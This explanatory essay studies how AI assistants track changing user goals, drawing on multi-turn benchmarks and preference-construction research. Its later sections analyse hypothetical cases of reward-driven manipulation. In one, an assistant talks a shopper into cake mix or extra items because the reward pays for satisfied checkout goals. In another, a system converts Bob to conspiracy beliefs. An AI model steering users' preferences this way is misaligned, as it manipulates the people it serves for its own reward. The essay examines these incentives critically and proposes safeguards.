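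OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command to resolve conflicts between the company's aims, such as helping users and preventing serious harm. According to the *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. In Sikes and Sreedharan's tests, the person's plan relied on false premises of this kind.

Both companies say their models don't always follow these documents. The documents are therefore evidence of what the companies want, but only tests can show whether a model interprets a request correctly.

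### The costs of asking and watching

Asking questions takes the user's time and attention on every task. Deng and colleagues' clarifier asked only 1.2 questions per task, but its customers were simulated and could not get tired of answering. Watching collects information without interrupting the user, but it intrudes on their privacy all day, including when they don't need help. It also takes time to become useful. Gumbo watched for 24 hours before making its first suggestion.

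Assistants that ask and assistants that watch also make different mistakes. An assistant that asks may fail to recognize that something is missing, ask after it has already acted, or read extra goals into the answer. But the user sees the question and may notice a misunderstanding. An assistant that watches can store a false conclusion without the user knowing. Gumbo lets people view and correct the sentences it stores about them, but they have to search the record for mistakes.

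Watching the user and asking questions can each find goals that the other would miss. Suppose a guest emails the cake shopper about a milk allergy, and the shopper forgets to tell the assistant. An assistant that watches the shopper's email could learn about the allergy there. If the guest had phoned instead, the assistant would have to think of asking about allergies.

None of these studies tested both methods on the same requests, but the methods could work together. One participant in the screen study suggested that the program check with the user when its confidence in a sentence was low. Shaikh and colleagues make a similar proposal for evidence that seems out of character, such as the phishing email. After reading the guest's message, the assistant could ask the shopper whether the cake should be dairy-free before buying any butter.

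## Users who change their minds, and assistants that change them

When the assistant asks whether the cake should be dairy-free and the shopper says yes, the answer could mean three different things. The shopper may have known about the guest's allergy all along and forgotten to mention it. They may never have thought about dairy, and decided on the spot that a dairy-free cake would be safer. Or they may have wanted buttercream until they read the guest's email. The assistant should update its list of goals differently in each case:

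| What happened | Change to the list | Earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper revealed a goal they already had | Add "no dairy" as a goal that was true from the start | Recheck the cart, because any butter in it was always a mistake |
| The shopper formed a goal while talking | Add "no dairy" with a lower weight, and note which question prompted it | Don't count them as evidence for or against the new goal |
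| The shopper replaced a goal | Remove "buttercream", add "no dairy", and keep "vanilla" and "for 12" | Take out the butter, and stop counting earlier requests for buttercream |

If an assistant assumes that a shopper who changed their mind had the new goal all along, it will count the shopper's earlier requests as evidence against that goal, since someone who had always wanted a dairy-free cake would be unlikely to ask for buttercream. If it mistakes a newly revealed goal for a change of mind, it may discard earlier goals that still apply, such as the size of the cake. If it treats an answer made up on the spot as a firm goal, it may reject a cake that the shopper would have liked better. An open-universe assistance game can represent all three cases, but the shopper's words often don't show which one has occurred.

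### How a question can shape the answer

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which people seemed to work out what they wanted only when asked. In one, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered two bets to people at a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

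When people chose between the two bets, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the riskier one higher. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, the figure was 87%. Slovic explains that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amount a bet could win. In a later experiment, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like movie passes and dinners instead of cash.

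An assistant that asks a shopper to choose between two frostings might get a different answer from one that asks how much the shopper would pay for each. There is no more reason to treat one answer as the shopper's true preference than the other.

This evidence has limits. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. A milk allergy doesn't depend on how the assistant asks about it. Economists also eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone who bakes every week may have equally settled views on frosting.

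*The Synthesis of Preference* describes a broader critique by the marketing researcher Simonson, who argued that researchers had exaggerated the effect by using methods likely to produce it, and that people also have stable, inherent preferences. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, calls the idea of an inherent preference unclear but agrees that some preferences are stable.

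A preference formed on the spot can still be informative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses the human ratings that companies use to train language models. It suggests that a rater who picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those. An assistant could record the reason along with the goal. If the shopper chose strawberries because a guest dislikes very sweet cakes, the reason would still be useful after the strawberries sold out.

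### When the user reveals a goal piece by piece

Reveals are the easiest of the three cases to test, because the goal exists before the conversation starts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and cut each into pieces. One is a math problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the cut-up version, the user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready, then adds at most one fact per turn. A model given every fact except the melting would answer three hours, and would have to correct this to five once the user mentioned it.

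GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which fact to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model gave the right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task, and scores were 39% lower on average than with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1's results were typical:

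| Task | Complete instruction | All the pieces at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Using software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Most of the drop came from the models becoming less consistent. Their scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The middle column shows that little of the drop came from information lost when the researchers cut up the instructions.

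Laban and colleagues traced the problem to four behaviors. The models proposed full solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They relied too much on their own earlier answers, gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions. The two reasoning models were no better, and their replies were a third longer. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

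Repeating the user's facts recovered only part of the lost performance. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four tasks when it received complete instructions and 59.1 when it received them one piece at a time. It reached 65.3 when the user repeated all earlier facts at every turn, and 76.6 when the user repeated everything once at the end. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate their requirements, and then to paste the result into a new conversation.

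Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that guessing early is a sensible way to be helpful, and that the simulated users made the problem worse by not correcting wrong guesses. The model may then take the next fact the user gives as a sign that the user accepted its answer. They add a second model that learns from past conversations how a user expresses things, and rewrites the user's messages as one complete instruction. It learned, for example, that a user who hasn't explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it. Adding this second model reduced the drop in performance for several models.

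They also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the user's messages leave out information. Information is missing early in a conversation, but by the last turn the user has given the model everything it needs. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to the piecemeal version as they would to the complete one. The models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance, which suggests that training can correct much of the problem.

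### When the goal itself changes

The users in that study never change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, a benchmark from July 2026, Tack, Laban and Neville also let them revise and replace their requests. The user's hidden goal consists of a task and its details, and the program records which details the user has revealed and what the correct answer is. The goal can affect the conversation in three ways:

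- Reveal: the user adds a detail, for example that they are vegan and need a restaurant that suits them.
- Revision: the user changes a detail, such as looking in Brooklyn instead of New York as a whole.
- Switch: the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table instead of finding a restaurant. Some of the old details still apply.

Revisions and switches both replace something the user wanted. The benchmark has no case of a user forming a goal while talking, because the program sets every goal beforehand.

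The researchers worked backwards from existing test questions, using each one as the user's final goal. A language model invented wrong details for the user to correct later, as well as earlier tasks that could have led to the final one. A program then scheduled the changes and turned each into a message by adding a stock phrase, such as "Wait, I need to correct that," to the new information. For the research questions, a language model made these messages sound more natural, and a check ensured that the rewording kept names and numbers intact.

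Only the final turn counts towards the score, because only the final goal comes from the original test and has a reliable answer. This avoids the need for a language-model judge, but it misses mistakes in earlier turns. For example, a shopping assistant that ordered butter halfway through and cancelled it before the end would get full marks.

The main test included two changes of each kind, for six in total. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the complete request in one message and then with the changing goal:

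| Model | Math | Database queries | Research questions | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

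The zeros are poor evidence about whether the models understood the user. Several models, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 actions per turn, nearly all of them on exploring the code. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 had a limit of 200.

The researchers also tested each kind of change separately. GPT-5.5 scored as follows:

| Changes | Math | Database queries | Research questions | Software fixes |
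|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Tack and colleagues describe switches as the hardest kind of change, which fits the results for math and database queries. But on research questions, GPT-5.5 did much worse when the user only revealed details gradually. The software test had 50 problems, so a two-point difference there is one problem.

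The changes lowered accuracy more than the length of the conversation did. GPT-5.1 solved 87% of the math problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. Adding three turns that repeated earlier messages left accuracy about the same (87.5%), but using those turns for three more changes lowered it to 82%. When the researchers asked the model to state the user's current goal, it was right 98% of the time in conversations with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches.

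Training on math conversations of this kind also helps. After fewer than 50 steps, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 64% to 76% when goals changed, and it did no worse on complete requests.

In all these tests, the user's goals follow a schedule that the assistant can't affect, but a real assistant's suggestions can change what the user wants.

### Why an assistant might gain by changing the goal

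Suppose the shopper wants to bake a cake from scratch, and the assistant has a 60% chance of finding all the ingredients. Cake mix is always in stock. If the assistant starts by praising the mix, the shopper has an 80% chance of deciding to buy it instead. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if the cart satisfies the shopper's goal at checkout, and 0 otherwise.

| Assistant's choice | Expected reward, using the goal at checkout | Expected reward, using the original goal |
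|---|---|---|
| Look for the ingredients | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Praise the mix first | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Training this assistant to satisfy the shopper's goal at checkout is enough to favour praising the mix, even if nobody designs it to manipulate people, and most shoppers would leave satisfied. Ma and colleagues' reward counts satisfied goals, so it also favours giving the shopper new goals that are easy to satisfy. An assistant that talks the shopper into wanting candles, napkins and paper plates can earn three extra points with very little work.

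The same suggestion can also be good service. If the shop has run out of flour, mentioning the mix could save the party. A designer therefore can't simply forbid the assistant to influence what the shopper wants.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It describes the state of the world and the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change either. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so a person can judge the same action differently in different states of mind.

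In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob currently values seeing them at −100, but once he believes them, he would value seeing more at +100 each time. Doing nothing earns 0. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. If every step is scored by his original preferences, the same ten steps total −1,000.

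The researchers prove a more general version of this result. Suppose a person can have only two sets of preferences, and the assistant can cause a permanent change from one to the other. An assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if its average reward afterward would be higher than the best it could earn without the change.

They compare eight standards for deciding which preferences should count:

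| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system converts Bob because later rewards outweigh the first loss |
| Those the person has at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Those the person had at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind |
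| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
| Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at the current step, ignoring the future | The system may choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later |
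| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set is correct |
| All possible sets, which must each rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Using people's original preferences can still give a system reason to influence them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. According to his original preferences, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

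Planning only a short way ahead can prevent slow manipulation, but it isn't a reliable remedy either, because it fails to account for long-term harms. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored recommendation systems that look further ahead, partly to avoid clickbait.

The last standard is the researchers' own proposal and the most cautious. In the cake example, it would allow the assistant to find flour faster, which is good for the shopper whether or not they later prefer the mix. It would rule out praising the mix if the shopper had more than a 12% chance of finding the ingredients alone. But it would also rule out useful advice if even one possible version of the shopper disliked it.

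Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows how people's preferences will change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They also note that "doing nothing" can be hard to define. Their model can't directly express a preference about future preferences. For example, someone might ask an assistant to refuse their future requests for fast food. When they later ask for a burger, the assistant has to decide which request to honour.

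### Replies and later evidence

Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help each other in acceptable ways without solving this problem. Doctors are one example. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean, who argued that a doctor who explains a patient's options is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take a similar view of AI. Since any assistant will influence what its users want, they propose governing that influence instead of looking for a fixed set of preferences to satisfy. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent, well informed, and endorsed by the person on reflection, with limits on manipulation. These conditions would allow a teacher to interest a student in chemistry, but a designer would still have to decide how to measure each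 one.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about whether current training rewards unwanted influence. Part of the paper tests preference models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a reply could weaken the user's judgment, for example because the user asked what to do. They then generated several replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and picked the one the preference model scored highest. If the preference model favoured harmful replies, generating more replies to choose from should have made harmful ones more common among those picked.

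The preference model showed no strong tendency of this kind, although raw user feedback would have suggested one. This difference fits the concern about the risk of optimizing for a person's approval in the moment, and suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But the conversations were artificial, the grader sometimes classified similar replies differently, and weakening someone's judgment is not the same as changing their goals.

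### Showing the list and asking first

If the assistant showed its list of goals, the shopper could correct a misunderstanding before it affected the cart. A related test in the evolving-intent benchmark gave the list to the model instead of the user. When the program restated the correct current goal at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries with two switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the complete request came in one message. So an accurate list helps, but earlier parts of the conversation can still mislead the model. Users' corrections may also fail to make the list more accurate, as happened with the movie profiles in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study.

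Asking before adding or dropping a goal should help most when the user switches tasks, because the assistant then has to work out which old goals still apply. It could ask, "You've changed to chocolate. Is it still for 12?" But asking doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to influence the user, because a user it has talked into buying cake mix will confirm that they want it.

To address that incentive, the assistant could record who first suggested each goal and earn nothing for satisfying its own suggestions. Praising the mix would then have an expected reward of 0.12 instead of 0.92, so the assistant would do better to look for the ingredients. Neither conversation benchmark can test this rule, because their users never adopt a goal that the assistant suggests. The rule would also give the assistant no reason to mention the mix when the shop had run out of flour. The designer could make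 an exception when the original goal is impossible, but the assistant might then gain by giving up the search too soon.
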